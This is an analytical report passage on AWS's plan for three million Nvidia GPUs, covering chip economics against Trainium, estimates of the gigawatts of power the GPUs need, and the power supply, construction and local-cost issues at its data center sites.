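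AWS has plenty of room to set such a price. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 GB300 vs MI355X* measured 17,187 tokens a second per GPU on Nvidia's GB300, at a cost to the owner of about 4 cents per million tokens. That is roughly $2.50 an hour, less than a fifth of AWS's list price for a Blackwell Ultra. How much customers save by switching therefore depends heavily on how AWS prices the two chips. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported that AWS raised GPU prices in July, for the second time that year.

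### How Amazon and Nvidia are joining the two lines

Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, will use some of Nvidia's technology. NVLink is the set of fast links between the GPUs in an NVL72 cabinet, and NVLink Fusion lets other companies' chips use those links. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that AWS was designing Trainium4 to work with NVLink and with MGX, Nvidia's standard rack design. Nvidia called this the first step in a collaboration that would last several chip generations.

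Amazon mainly gains time, because it can get racks, power equipment and cooling from companies that already make them for Nvidia systems, and AWS already runs many GPUs in MGX racks. If both kinds of chip fit similar racks, AWS may also be able to prepare a building before deciding which chips to install. That would help Amazon, which prefers to commit to chips only a few months ahead.

The August 2026 agreement pairs NVLink Fusion with NVHBM, Nvidia's custom version of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI chip. Nvidia expects this to give Trainium faster memory that uses less power, and to let Amazon combine Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in a shared rack design, according to StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs in 2027-2028*. The companies are working on it with memory suppliers but haven't announced which Trainium generation will use it first.

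These arrangements make Trainium less independent of Nvidia. For Trainium3, Amazon designed its own switch to connect the chips in a rack. If Trainium4 racks rely on NVLink instead, a delay at Nvidia could hold up Amazon's own chips as well as the GPUs it buys from Nvidia, and Nvidia would presumably earn something on each rack. Using NVHBM would add to the risk, because memory is already scarce and Nvidia could gain some influence over how much Amazon gets.

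Amazon would keep some protection because it still designs the processor itself and has its own network for connecting racks. It has also built in-rack links before, so a later Trainium could go back to using Amazon's own, although redesigning the chip and its rack would probably take years. Both companies depend on TSMC in any case, so a serious problem there would affect both Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs.

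### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Until now, customers could use Trainium only by renting it from AWS. *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips* (Curry, 2026) reported in June that Amazon might start selling the chips, and Jassy confirmed the plan in October. Amazon intends to ship Trainium to customers' own data centers from late 2027, at first as complete systems.

Jassy expects outside sales to become a multibillion-dollar business. At $25,000 a chip, $5 billion in sales would mean selling 200,000 chips. Amazon's engineers are already testing Trainium in data centers that AWS didn't build and with other companies' networking equipment.

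Selling Trainium chips to others could raise or lower AWS's Nvidia orders. While TSMC's capacity is tight, each chip Amazon sells leaves one fewer for AWS to install, so AWS might need more GPUs. In the longer run, more Trainium users should lead to more software that runs on it, which would lower porting costs for AWS's customers.

Amazon's internal structure could create conflict over whether to sell Trainium chips or keep them for AWS. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) explain that Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design group, has its own accounts and belongs to an organization under DeSantis, who reports to Jassy, not Garman. They think Amazon can undercut rivals that charge "huge markups". If outside buyers paid well for Trainium, DeSantis would have a good reason to supply them, even if Garman wanted the same chips for AWS.

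Outside sales of its chips also make Amazon a direct competitor of Nvidia, which supplies its GPUs and will soon supply the links for Trainium4. Nvidia has little reason to punish such a large customer, but the competition gives it less reason to prioritize Amazon in a shortage.

### What would move orders away from Nvidia

Trainium4 is the most likely reason for AWS to shift from Nvidia GPUs toward its own chips. If it arrives on time, performs nearly as well as Rubin Ultra in independent tests and costs Amazon much less, AWS would have a strong reason to replace some of the GPUs due in 2028. Based on the range of speeds above, Amazon would need 140,000 to 280,000 Trainium4s to match the combined 4-bit speed of 100,000 Rubin Ultras, and TSMC would have to find the capacity to make them.

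A delay to Rubin Ultra or another large rise in Nvidia's prices would also make Trainium more attractive. Higher memory prices alone might not, since Trainium needs high-bandwidth memory too.

The end of the shortage would probably matter more than either. As long as AWS can rent out every chip it installs, it gains little by favoring Nvidia's GPUs or its own chips. Once it has spare machines, it would rather rent out the ones with the higher margin. It could then lower Trainium prices to attract customers and buy fewer new GPUs, as far as its agreement with Nvidia allows.

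Amazon has some way to go before that happens. Customers' commitments to spend on Trainium were more than 20 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to 鲍, but in December The Information's *Amazon Chases Google's TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* described AWS as having been a laggard in AI chips. If a contract specifically promises GPUs, as OpenAI's $38 billion agreement does, AWS also needs the customer's consent to replace them.

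## Calculating the electricity the GPUs need

AWS's three million GPUs would need roughly 9.5 gigawatts, with a plausible range of about 7 to 14. The estimate depends mainly on how many Rubin Ultras AWS gets and how many GPUs it runs per gigawatt of available power. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025 for everything it runs, so even the lowest estimate equals about 21 months of growth at that rate.

### From one rack to a whole data center

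The calculation starts with the power of a rack and adds the equipment around it:

facility power = number of GPUs × (rack power ÷ GPUs per rack) × allowance for networking and storage × PUE

Rack power is the electricity a full cabinet can draw. Dividing it by the cabinet's number of GPUs gives each GPU's share, which includes the CPUs and switches in the same cabinet. The allowance covers equipment in other cabinets, such as storage servers and the switches that link cabinets. The terms before PUE give IT power, the electricity used by the computing equipment. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of facility power to IT power, so multiplying by it adds cooling and electrical losses.

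One gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts, so three million GPUs would need 6 GW if each required 2 kilowatts in total, and 9 GW if each required 3 kilowatts.

The GPU's power rating alone greatly understates the electricity needed. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes notes on AI hardware, gives a maximum of 1,400 watts for the Blackwell Ultra in a GB300 system, or about 101 kilowatts for 72 of them. But Lenovo lists its 72-GPU GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts. The 36 CPUs, at 300 watts each, account for 10.8 of the other 34 kilowatts, and switches, network adapters, drives and fans use most of the rest. Three million Blackwell Ultras would need 4.2 GW for the chips alone, but about 7 GW with everything else included.

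AWS reported an average PUE of 1.14 for 2025, slightly better than 1.15 the year before. AWS's *Australia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 1.07 for Melbourne, and its *United Kingdom Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 1.23 for London. An estimate of 9.5 GW would become 8.9 GW if every site matched Melbourne, or 10.2 GW if every site matched London. These PUEs are yearly averages, and cooling takes more power on a hot afternoon.

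Most of the estimates below assume that networking and storage add 10% to the power the racks use, and the high case assumes 20%. The higher figure comes from Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, which allots 5 megawatts to 16 Rubin racks with their networking, storage and cooling. The racks take 3.6 megawatts of that, at 227 kilowatts each. After an allowance for cooling based on AWS's average PUE, the power left for the other equipment is about 20% of what the racks use.

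### Rack power for the three generations

| Generation | Rack power | GPUs per rack | Rack power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 135 kW, up to 155 kW at peak | 72 | 1.9–2.2 kW |
| Rubin | about 190–230 kW | 72 | 2.6–3.2 kW |
| Rubin Ultra | 600 kW | 144 | 4.2 kW |

Server makers give fairly similar power figures for Blackwell Ultra. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives a maximum of 140 kilowatts, close to Lenovo's figure. The Rubin range comes from 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, and Supermicro's figure of 227 kilowatts is near the top of that range.

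The Rubin Ultra figure, 600 kilowatts per rack, is the oldest and least certain. Huang gave it in March 2025, when Nvidia called the system NVL576, Data Center Dynamics reported. That name counted the four dies in each of the 144 GPU packages, according to heise online, so the 600 kilowatts should be divided by 144 rather than 576, which gives about 4.2 kilowatts per GPU. A newer version of the rack's power equipment has seven 110-kilowatt supply units, according to Lockwood. If one is a spare, the other six can deliver 660 kilowatts, so the original figure still looks reasonable.

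Each new generation of GPU draws more power but does much more arithmetic per watt. A Rubin Ultra draws a little over twice as much power as a Blackwell Ultra and does about seven times as much arithmetic.

### Fitting more GPUs into the same power

Data-center designers usually reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at once. Racks rarely do that, so some of the reserved power goes unused. Nvidia sells MaxLPS, a set of technologies that tracks each rack's power use and makes the surplus available to other racks. In one of Nvidia's examples, 170 kilowatts of a 540-kilowatt budget went unused, which was enough to add another rack.

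Nvidia projects that MaxLPS can fit up to 40% more Rubins into a given amount of power. The company's specifications put 40,000 Rubins in a 100-megawatt site with MaxLPS, or 2.5 kilowatts of the site's total power per Rubin. Without the 40% gain, each Rubin would need 3.5 kilowatts.

AWS may not achieve the full 40%. Nvidia's published tests used inference, and the company acknowledges that racks doing a lot of training draw more power on average, so fewer fit within the same power limit. The software that moves power between racks was also still a developer preview. In the inference tests, Nvidia reduced the power reserved for a Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts. Both settings are for a particular inference job and are below the rack's maximum draw, so using them in the formula would give too low an answer.

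Nvidia also assumes a less efficient site than AWS's average. Of every 100 megawatts, it assigns 20 to cooling and other facility overhead, 10 to losses in the racks and 10 to time lost to failures, restarts and saving progress. That leaves 60 for AI work. AWS's average PUE of 1.14 implies facility overhead of about 12 megawatts.

### Low, middle and high cases

The three cases use the same two mixes of GPUs as the cost estimates. The late-weighted one has more Rubins and Rubin Ultras.

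| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of generations | Early-weighted | Early-weighted | Late-weighted |
| Blackwell Ultra rack | 135 kW | 135 kW | 155 kW |
| Rubin rack | 210 kW | 210 kW | 230 kW |
| Rubin Ultra rack | 600 kW | 600 kW | 600 kW |
| Networking and storage | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| PUE | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Gain from sharing power | 40% more GPUs | None | None |
| **2 million GPUs** | **5.1 GW** | **7.1 GW** | **10.1 GW** |
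| **3 million GPUs** | **6.8 GW** | **9.5 GW** | **13.9 GW** |

For a Rubin in the middle case, the formula gives:

210 kW ÷ 72 × 1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 3.66 kW

The same steps give 2.35 kilowatts for a Blackwell Ultra and 5.23 for a Rubin Ultra, so the total for three million is:

(1.5 million × 2.35) + (1.2 million × 3.66) + (0.3 million × 5.23) ≈ 9.5 million kW, or 9.5 GW

The row for two million GPUs shows the batch Amazon announced in August, assuming the million announced in March are the oldest models. The August batch is two-thirds of the GPUs but needs about three-quarters of the power.

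Newer GPUs wouldn't necessarily push the total above the middle case. The late-weighted mix would need 8.6 GW with the middle case's rack figures and the full gain from sharing power.

As a check, the next table shows how much power other published designs imply for one Rubin, with everything included, and for three million GPUs if they were all Rubins. Kress's example is the 4.25-gigawatt site for 1.5 million GPUs that she described in August.

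| Basis | Per Rubin | 3 million Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, with MaxLPS | 2.5 kW | 7.5 GW |
| Kress's example site | 2.8 kW | 8.5 GW |
| Nvidia, without MaxLPS | 3.5 kW | 10.5 GW |
| The formula, middle case | 3.7 kW | 11.0 GW |
| Foxconn's one-gigawatt design | 3.9 kW | 11.7 GW |
| Supermicro's 5-megawatt block | 4.3 kW | 13.0 GW |

Nvidia's figures are the lowest. It has a reason to prefer low figures, because customers with limited power can buy more GPUs if each one needs less. The higher figures from Supermicro and Foxconn, which sell or assemble the equipment, may include an allowance for power peaks that AWS would manage in software.

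The largest AI data center operating in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, with 946 MW of IT power by Epoch AI's estimate that month. AWS's GPUs would need 8.3 GW of IT power in the middle case (9.5 ÷ 1.14), equivalent to nearly nine such sites, or between six and thirteen across the low and high cases.

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold up to 2025 would need about 30 GW. In the middle case, the GPUs in AWS's plan would supply nearly as much computing power as all of those chips with about a third of the electricity. Part of that difference arises because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling, while the formula here multiplies a Blackwell Ultra's rated power by only about 1.7.

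### Electricity used in a year

The gigawatt figures are the power AWS has to have available. To find the electricity the GPUs would actually use, multiply by the hours in a year and by the average load. Goldman Sachs assumes that US data centers use 70% of their capacity on average. At that load, the middle case gives:

9.5 million kW × 8,760 hours × 0.70 ≈ 58 billion kWh, or 58 terawatt-hours (TWh)

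That is about as much as 5.3 million American homes use. The United States uses a little over 4,000 TWh a year, so the GPUs would account for around 1.4% of that if they were all there. Some will be elsewhere, but most will probably be in the US, since S&P Global (2026) found that about 86% of the data-center capacity Amazon had built for itself was there.

Goldman Sachs estimates that US data-center demand averaged 31 GW in 2025, or 272 TWh over the year, and expects it to average 66 GW in 2027. AWS's three million GPUs would use about a fifth of the 2025 total, or a tenth of the 2027 total.

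If the GPUs ran at 90% load, they would use 75 TWh. A higher load is quite possible while customers are waiting for machines.

### How much power AWS has

Amazon publishes how much power capacity AWS adds but describes the total only by comparison with earlier years, and the starting point has shifted. In October 2025, Jassy said AWS had twice the power capacity it had in 2022 and was on track to double again by 2027 (quoted in Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*). By July 2026, according to Fortune, the target was to double the capacity of "2025". *Is Amazon Underestimated?* (Lahiri, 2026) cites a Bank of America analyst's figure of 1.2 GW for the capacity AWS added in the last quarter of 2025. If "2025" means the end of the year, the target for 2027 is about 2.4 GW higher than Jassy's October target.

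Amazon (2025) reported adding 3.8 GW in the twelve months to September 2025, while the 3.9 GW figure covers additions in calendar year 2025. The two periods share nine months, so adding the figures would count most of the power twice.

Jassy's remarks imply a minimum for AWS's total power capacity. If capacity doubled after 2022, AWS has since added as much as it had in 2022. It added 3.8 GW in the twelve months to autumn 2025 alone, so its total was at least 7.6 GW by then and 8.8 GW by the end of the year. Each gigawatt it added in 2023 and most of 2024 raises those totals by 2 GW.

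Outside estimates are higher:

- S&P Global counted more than 7.2 GW of IT capacity that Amazon had built for itself by early 2026. That leaves out leased sites. Rented space in other companies' data centers supplied about a fifth of Amazon's computing in 2024, according to Quartz (2026). Adding a fifth for those sites and 14% for cooling and losses gives about 10 GW.
- Bank of America expected AWS to add about 15 GW by 2027, according to AllMind AI's *Amazon's AWS expansion could drive potential revenue upside, analysts say*. If that is the amount needed to double, AWS had about 15 GW at the start. The summary is second-hand and doesn't explain the figure, so it deserves some caution.

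The total can also be estimated from Amazon's water use. Its data centers took in about 2.5 billion gallons in 2025, according to WaterTech Online's *Amazon reports industry-leading data center water efficiency*, and Amazon reported using 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour. Amazon's *Water stewardship* page specifies that these are kilowatt-hours of IT load.

2.5 billion gallons × 3.785 liters ÷ 0.12 ≈ 79 billion kWh
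79 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 9 GW

That figure is the average IT load over the year, excluding cooling and spare capacity, and Quartz reports that the water figure excludes rented space. This load is already more than the 7.2 GW that S&P Global counted, so either that count is incomplete or Amazon's two water figures don't cover exactly the same sites. The water calculation suggests a figure in the upper half of a range of 10 to 15 GW for the end of 2025.

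It is also unclear whether Amazon's capacity totals refer to IT power or facility power. Jassy described the capacity as consisting of "power, data center and chips", which doesn't settle the question. If the totals refer to IT power, they should be compared with 8.3 GW for the three million GPUs, not 9.5 GW.

### The GPUs' share of AWS's growth

On Amazon's schedule, AWS should have installed about two million of the three million GPUs by the end of 2027, the deadline for its power target. These would be the earlier models, which use less power. In the early-weighted mix, they would be 1.5 million Blackwell Ultras and 500,000 Rubins, which together would need about 5.4 GW.

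| | If AWS had 10 GW at the end of 2025 | If AWS had 15 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Power added in 2026 and 2027 to double | 10 GW | 15 GW |
| Needed by GPUs installed by the end of 2027 | 5.4 GW | 5.4 GW |
| Left for Trainium, ordinary servers and the rest | 4.6 GW | 9.6 GW |
| GPUs' share of the added power | 54% | 36% |
| GPUs' share of AWS's total at the end of 2027 | 27% | 18% |

If Amazon is measuring from the autumn of 2025 instead, AWS has 2.4 GW less to add in those two years. The GPUs' share of the added power would then rise to 71% or 43%.

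Trainium needs much of the remaining power. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Trainium contracts could take up to 7 GW, though over a longer period. If half of that were running by the end of 2027, ordinary servers and other AI chips would get 1.1 GW of the new power in the first column or 6.1 GW in the second. The 1.1 GW looks too low for a core business that was growing by at least 16% a year in mid-2026. AWS could free some power by retiring old servers or by sharing power between racks. With the full 40% gain from sharing, the GPUs due by the end of 2027 would need only 3.8 GW.

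So the target is probably large enough for the GPUs if AWS started from closer to 15 GW, but it would leave very little margin if AWS started from 10 GW.

The last million GPUs arrive in 2028, after the end date of the doubling target. They need another 4.1 GW in the middle case, slightly more than AWS added for all purposes in 2025. In the high case, they would need 5.7 GW if they were all Rubin Ultras. According to Millward, Jassy said in October 2026 that AWS could see its large capacity deals, some measured in gigawatts, into 2029.

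## Finding the power and building the sites

AWS can probably afford the electricity its GPUs need, but it may struggle to get enough by the end of 2028. In northern Indiana, new power plants and transmission lines for Amazon will cost about $7 billion, which is modest next to the price of the computers they will power. But Amazon's demand there won't peak until 2032. The largest of the AWS campuses described below uses Amazon's own Trainium chips. Two newer projects that might hold Nvidia GPUs would supply only an eighth to a fifth of the roughly 9.5 gigawatts the plan needs by its deadline.

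### Ways to get electricity

A cloud company can connect a new data center to the grid, contract for power from an existing nuclear plant, pay for new gas plants, or build solar and wind farms with batteries. It can also lease a building that already has power. Amazon often combines these options. The lead times and prices in the table are rough figures for the United States, and the emissions figures cover only electricity generation.

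| Route | Time to get power | Cost | CO2 per kWh | Amazon example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 2 to 7 years | 6–9 cents per kWh, plus upgrades | About 0.37 kg | Northwest Louisiana: size undisclosed, under construction |
| Existing nuclear plant | Months to several years | At least 6 cents per kWh | Almost none | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania: up to 1,920 MW, in full by 2032 |
| New gas plant | 4 to 7 years | 6 cents per kWh, plus financing and upkeep | 0.35–0.4 kg | Northern Indiana: up to 2,400 MW, approved June 2026 |
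| Solar or wind with batteries | 2 to 5 years | 5–13 cents per kWh | Almost none | Louisiana: up to 200 MW of solar, without dedicated batteries |
| Leased building with power | Months, if one is empty | Rent, plus electricity | Depends on the supplier | Amazon's Louisiana campuses, which a developer owns |

Before connecting a large data center, a utility studies whether its grid can carry the extra load. Even if the grid can, the utility may be short of electricity. In November 2025, Amazon complained to Oregon's regulator that the utility PacifiCorp had failed to provide enough power for Amazon's new campuses there.

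Even a finished grid connection may not supply power all the time. Entergy warned Amazon that the utility would have to start cutting the company's Mississippi data centers off the grid at peak times, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*. Accepting such interruptions can be reasonable. If a grid runs short for 100 hours a year, a data center with enough batteries or generators to cover those hours can use the grid for the other 99% or so of the year without waiting for a new power plant.

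Amazon's main nuclear contract is with Talen Energy, which runs the Susquehanna plant. AWS bought a data center campus beside the plant in 2024 and planned to take power directly from it. Other utilities objected that the campus would benefit from the grid without paying its share, and federal regulators rejected an expansion of the arrangement. In June 2025, Talen and Amazon agreed to deliver the power over the grid instead, and raised the amount to 1,920 MW through 2042. Talen expected about $18 billion in revenue, which gives a minimum price:

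1,920 MW × 8,760 hours × 17 years ≈ 286 billion kWh
$18 billion ÷ 286 billion kWh ≈ 6.3 cents per kWh

The actual price is probably higher, because Amazon starts with less than the full amount of power. The contract also adds no electricity to the grid, so Susquehanna's previous customers need a replacement, which may well come from gas.

Amazon is paying for new gas plants for its northern Indiana project. GenCo, a new affiliate of the utility NIPSCO, will build two 1,300-megawatt plants and a 400-megawatt battery. Utility Dive reported that the project will cost $7 billion, including NIPSCO's transmission lines. GenCo's president told the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) that the turbines would go to NIPSCO's Schahfer power station and the battery to a former power station in Lake County, so the plants won't be on Amazon's own sites.

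GenCo will install simple gas turbines first and later convert them to combined-cycle plants, which use the turbines' waste heat to generate more electricity. This may provide some power sooner, but until they are converted, the turbines will burn roughly 50% more gas per kilowatt-hour than the combined-cycle plants. After the conversion, supplying 2,400 MW at a 70% average load would emit 5 to 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as 1.2 million American cars.

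Solar and wind farms are faster to build, but a data center needs power day and night. Amazon has invested in up to 200 MW of solar power in Louisiana, which it estimates can supply about 44,000 homes. At an average of 1.25 kilowatts a home, that is only about 55 MW. Batteries can cover short gaps, but Energy-Storage.news gives the capacity of the Indiana battery as 1.6 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply Amazon's full 2,400 MW for 40 minutes.

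Leasing is the quickest route if a suitable building exists. Jassy said in October that AWS owned most of its capacity or held it on long leases, and he harshly criticized renting from "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in hosting GPUs. According to Millward, he put the operating margin on neocloud capacity about 35 percentage points below that on long-leased data centers. If a long-leased site earned AWS's average margin of 39%, $100 of revenue would yield $39 of operating profit there and $4 on neocloud capacity. Jassy was promoting AWS's own approach, but even if the gap were half as large, neoclouds would be an expensive way to meet a deadline.

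AWS can also use its customers' own data centers, where it installs the "AI Factories" it began offering in late 2025 (Data Center Frontier, *AWS Scales AI Infrastructure Across Data Centers, Power, and Networks*, 2025). Any of the planned GPUs that go there would presumably use power the customer has already secured.

### Three projects compared

| | Northwest Louisiana | New Carlisle, Indiana | Northern Indiana expansion |
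|---|---|---|---|
| Planned power | Undisclosed, perhaps 0.4–1.2 GW | Up to 2.2 GW | Up to 2.4 GW |
| Supplier | SWEPCO | Indiana Michigan Power | NIPSCO and GenCo |
| Opening | Late 2027 or early 2028 | October 2025 | Power from January 2027 |
| Chips | Undisclosed | Trainium2 | Undisclosed |

Amazon (2026) announced a $12 billion investment in northwest Louisiana in February and added $6 billion in August for a third campus, in Shreveport. STACK Infrastructure, a data center developer, will build and own all three campuses, so AWS will presumably be a long-term tenant. The company described the $18 billion as a planned total, and construction will take years, although CRN's coverage suggests that Amazon is investing all of it in 2026.

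Neither Amazon nor the state has announced how much power the campuses will use, but the budget allows a rough estimate. A gigawatt of capacity costs $14.6 billion to $20 billion without computer racks, or $47 billion with them. Amazon's $18 billion would therefore pay for 0.9 to 1.2 GW if it excludes the racks, or about 0.4 GW if it includes them.

The opening date is also uncertain. In its *Amazon* entry for the Shreveport campus, the industry directory Baxtel expects the first buildings to operate by late 2027 or early 2028. It puts the full cost at $10 billion, not $6 billion, perhaps because it includes STACK's own spending. Baxtel reports that Shreveport's city council approved the campus in December 2025, eight months before Amazon announced it, which fits Garman's account of securing sites well ahead of the chips.

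AWS built its New Carlisle campus for Anthropic on 1,200 acres of farmland. AWS put up the first seven buildings in less than a year and filled them with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025). By October 2026, the site had 1,037 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. That is more than xAI's Colossus 2 had a month earlier.

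Epoch AI projects 1,925 MW of IT power in the first quarter of 2028. Multiplying by AWS's average PUE of 1.14 gives 2.2 GW of facility power, which matches the planned total. When Epoch AI put the site at 910 MW, however, satellite images showed roofs on buildings 17 and 18 but only cleared land for buildings 19 to 32. If AWS began work on those 14 buildings in the autumn of 2026, it would have about 17 months to finish them, so it would have to build faster than it did in the first year.

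The campus doesn't add to the three million GPUs, but it does show how much construction they require. Spread over 32 buildings, 1,925 MW comes to about 60 MW each. The GPUs need around 8.3 GW of IT power:

8,300 MW ÷ 60 MW ≈ 138 buildings

That is nearly one building a week from the March 2026 announcement to the end of 2028. AWS already had some of the buildings or had started work on them, and others will be at leased sites.

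Amazon plans a further $15 billion of data centers in northern Indiana. Its power contract runs for 15 years from January 2027, with demand rising in steps to as much as 2,400 MW by the end of 2032, according to Yussman (2026) at the financial data company FactSet. GenCo can't finish its gas plants by January 2027, so the first power must come from somewhere else. If demand rose steadily, Amazon would be using about 800 MW there at the end of 2028.

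The contract gives Amazon one chance, by March 2029, to cut the total by 1,200 MW. By then, AWS should have installed the last GPUs in the plan and will know much more about demand. The option protects Amazon if it has ordered too much power, but it also means half of the 2,400 MW is not yet firmly committed.

If the AWS sites in northern Indiana and Louisiana used only Nvidia GPUs, and all of the Louisiana capacity were ready in time, they would provide 1.2 to 2.0 GW by the end of 2028, or 13% to 21% of the power the plan needs. AWS has many other sites, including a campus in Montgomery County, Missouri, that it announced in June 2026. AWS doesn't publish which sites will get the GPUs, so outsiders can't check the power supply site by site.

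### What holds up construction

Many other companies are building data centers at the same time as AWS. *AWS Pours $6B Into New US Data Center* (Haranas, 2026) reports that more than 700 US data center projects with 45 GW of capacity are in the pipeline. The three million GPUs would need about a fifth as much power, although some will go into existing buildings or abroad. Most of the US projects need the same electrical equipment and kinds of workers.

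A data center's transformers lower the voltage of power from transmission lines to a level its equipment can use. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and by 2025 buyers often waited two to three years. With a 30-month wait, AWS would have needed to order a transformer by June 2026, two months before it announced the second batch of GPUs, to receive it by the end of 2028. A late order doesn't necessarily rule out a project, because a large company can reserve factory slots in advance or use a transformer it ordered for another site.

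Gas turbines are even harder to get, because few companies make large ones and their order books were full for years ahead. In August 2025, Louisiana's regulators approved three new gas plants totaling 2,262 MW for a Meta data center, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Amazon's plants in Indiana rely on the same few suppliers.

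Shortages of electricians and cooling technicians can also slow a project. STACK expects the Louisiana campuses to need up to 2,250 construction workers. In December 2026, Amazon announced a training center for skilled trades in Bossier City (Baton Rouge Business Report, *Amazon launches Louisiana training hub to support data center industry*, 2026). Short courses may help within months, but an American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so anyone who starts one in 2027 will qualify after the plan ends.

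The newest GPUs also need different buildings from many that AWS has already built. New Carlisle is cooled mostly by air, which suits Trainium2, but Rubin racks draw too much power for air cooling and need liquid cooling. AWS has designed equipment that adds liquid cooling to existing air-cooled halls, which is quicker than building new ones. But an old hall may have enough power for only a few Rubin racks in the space that held dozens of ordinary ones.

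Permitting problems can stop a project that has land and money. In February 2025, Minnesota's utility regulator refused to exempt Amazon from a review of whether the state needed the 250 diesel backup generators at its planned data center in Becker. Amazon suspended the project a few months later.

### Losing a finished site

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). AWS said the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Amazon urged customers in the affected areas to move their work to other parts of the world.

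AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers spaced far enough apart that a fire or power failure in one zone does not disable the others. A customer who keeps copies of data in two zones should lose nothing if one fails. In Bahrain, the damage affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

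On September 15, about six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS's statement that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively in" the Emirati zone, which is a narrower claim than the headline. AWS did not rule out reopening there. It was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update in the coming months. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

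Backups protect data but don't replace lost computing power. A 60-megawatt building could hold about 18,700 Rubin GPUs, which would cost $2 billion to replace at the estimated system price. Ordinary commercial insurance generally excludes acts of war. While GPUs are scarce, AWS would also have to take the replacements from another site's allocation.

The risk to the whole plan is limited because most of AWS's capacity is in the United States, but it could grow if more AI computing moves to the Gulf. Saudi Arabia wants Humain, a state-backed company, to eventually handle 6% of the world's AI work, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*.

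### Who pays for the grid

When a utility builds a power plant or transmission line, it normally recovers the cost from all its customers over decades. If it builds one for a data center that then closes or uses less power than planned, households and other businesses could have to pay the remaining cost. The risk is unusually large in northern Indiana, where NIPSCO expects all its other customers to need about 2.3 GW in 2028, slightly less than Amazon's eventual maximum.

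NIPSCO responded by putting the new plants in a separate company, GenCo. GenCo will own the plants and sell their output under a contract meant to keep the costs away from existing customers (Tomich, 2025, *Indiana utility’s data center strategy finds a test case with Amazon*). Amazon's parent company guarantees the payments, and Amazon owes defined costs if it abandons the project. On June 17, 2026, the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission approved the contract and, in a separate order, the power plants.

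This protects households well if Amazon leaves early, but less clearly after the contract ends. A gas plant can run for 30 years or more, twice as long as the contract. If Amazon doesn't renew, GenCo will need another buyer, and its owners may ask regulators to let ordinary customers take over the cost of the plants. The contract covers the plants' own costs, but Amazon's demand could still raise the price of gas or wholesale power in the region.

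Amazon has promised to pay 100% of the cost of the new energy infrastructure and grid upgrades its Louisiana campuses require. The state's Public Service Commission oversees the arrangement. AEP, SWEPCO's parent company, argues that large customers also help keep rates stable by sharing the cost of the existing system.

Whether that is true depends on the amounts. Suppose Amazon contributes $100 million a year towards shared lines and power stations. If its demand adds $60 million in shared costs that it isn't billed for directly, other customers gain $40 million. If it adds $150 million, they lose $50 million. Either outcome is possible even if Amazon promises to pay for new substations.

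Louisiana's regulators approved the Meta plants in August 2025, over objections from consumer, environmental and industrial groups. In June 2026, the state's governor set up a program to protect ratepayers from data center costs. Ohio's regulator took a stricter approach in July 2025, when it ordered large new data centers in AEP's territory to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Amazon and other technology companies had supported looser terms.

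Taxpayers also contribute, because Amazon is using Louisiana's sales tax exemption for data centers for the entire project, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Grows Northwest Louisiana Planned Investment to $18 Billion*. At the state rate of 5%, an exemption on $10 billion of equipment would be worth $500 million. Amazon's promise to pay its own utility costs does not cover this lost tax revenue.

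### Water, noise and local refusals

Amazon plans to spend up to $400 million on public water systems in northwest Louisiana. It will also pay Bossier City around $12 million a year for water, according to a parish official cited in *Amazon data center to generate $12M annually for Bossier City water service* (Svan, 2026). The company expects to use water for cooling only when it is above about 85 degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is less than 13% of the year.

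Water demand on those days can be much higher than the yearly average. At Amazon's average of 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour, 1 GW of IT load running all year would use about 278 million gallons, or 0.76 million a day. If it used all of that water during the hottest 13% of the year, about 47 days, it would need 5.9 million gallons a day, when households also use the most. The new pipes and treatment plants therefore matter more than the annual total. Amazon says it has checked with each utility that there will be enough capacity for existing customers.

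Data center noise comes mainly from cooling fans and from generators during tests or power cuts. Residents near AWS data centers in Manassas, Virginia, complained for months about a constant hum before AWS changed the fans. Quieter equipment can solve much of the problem but is cheaper to install before the building opens.

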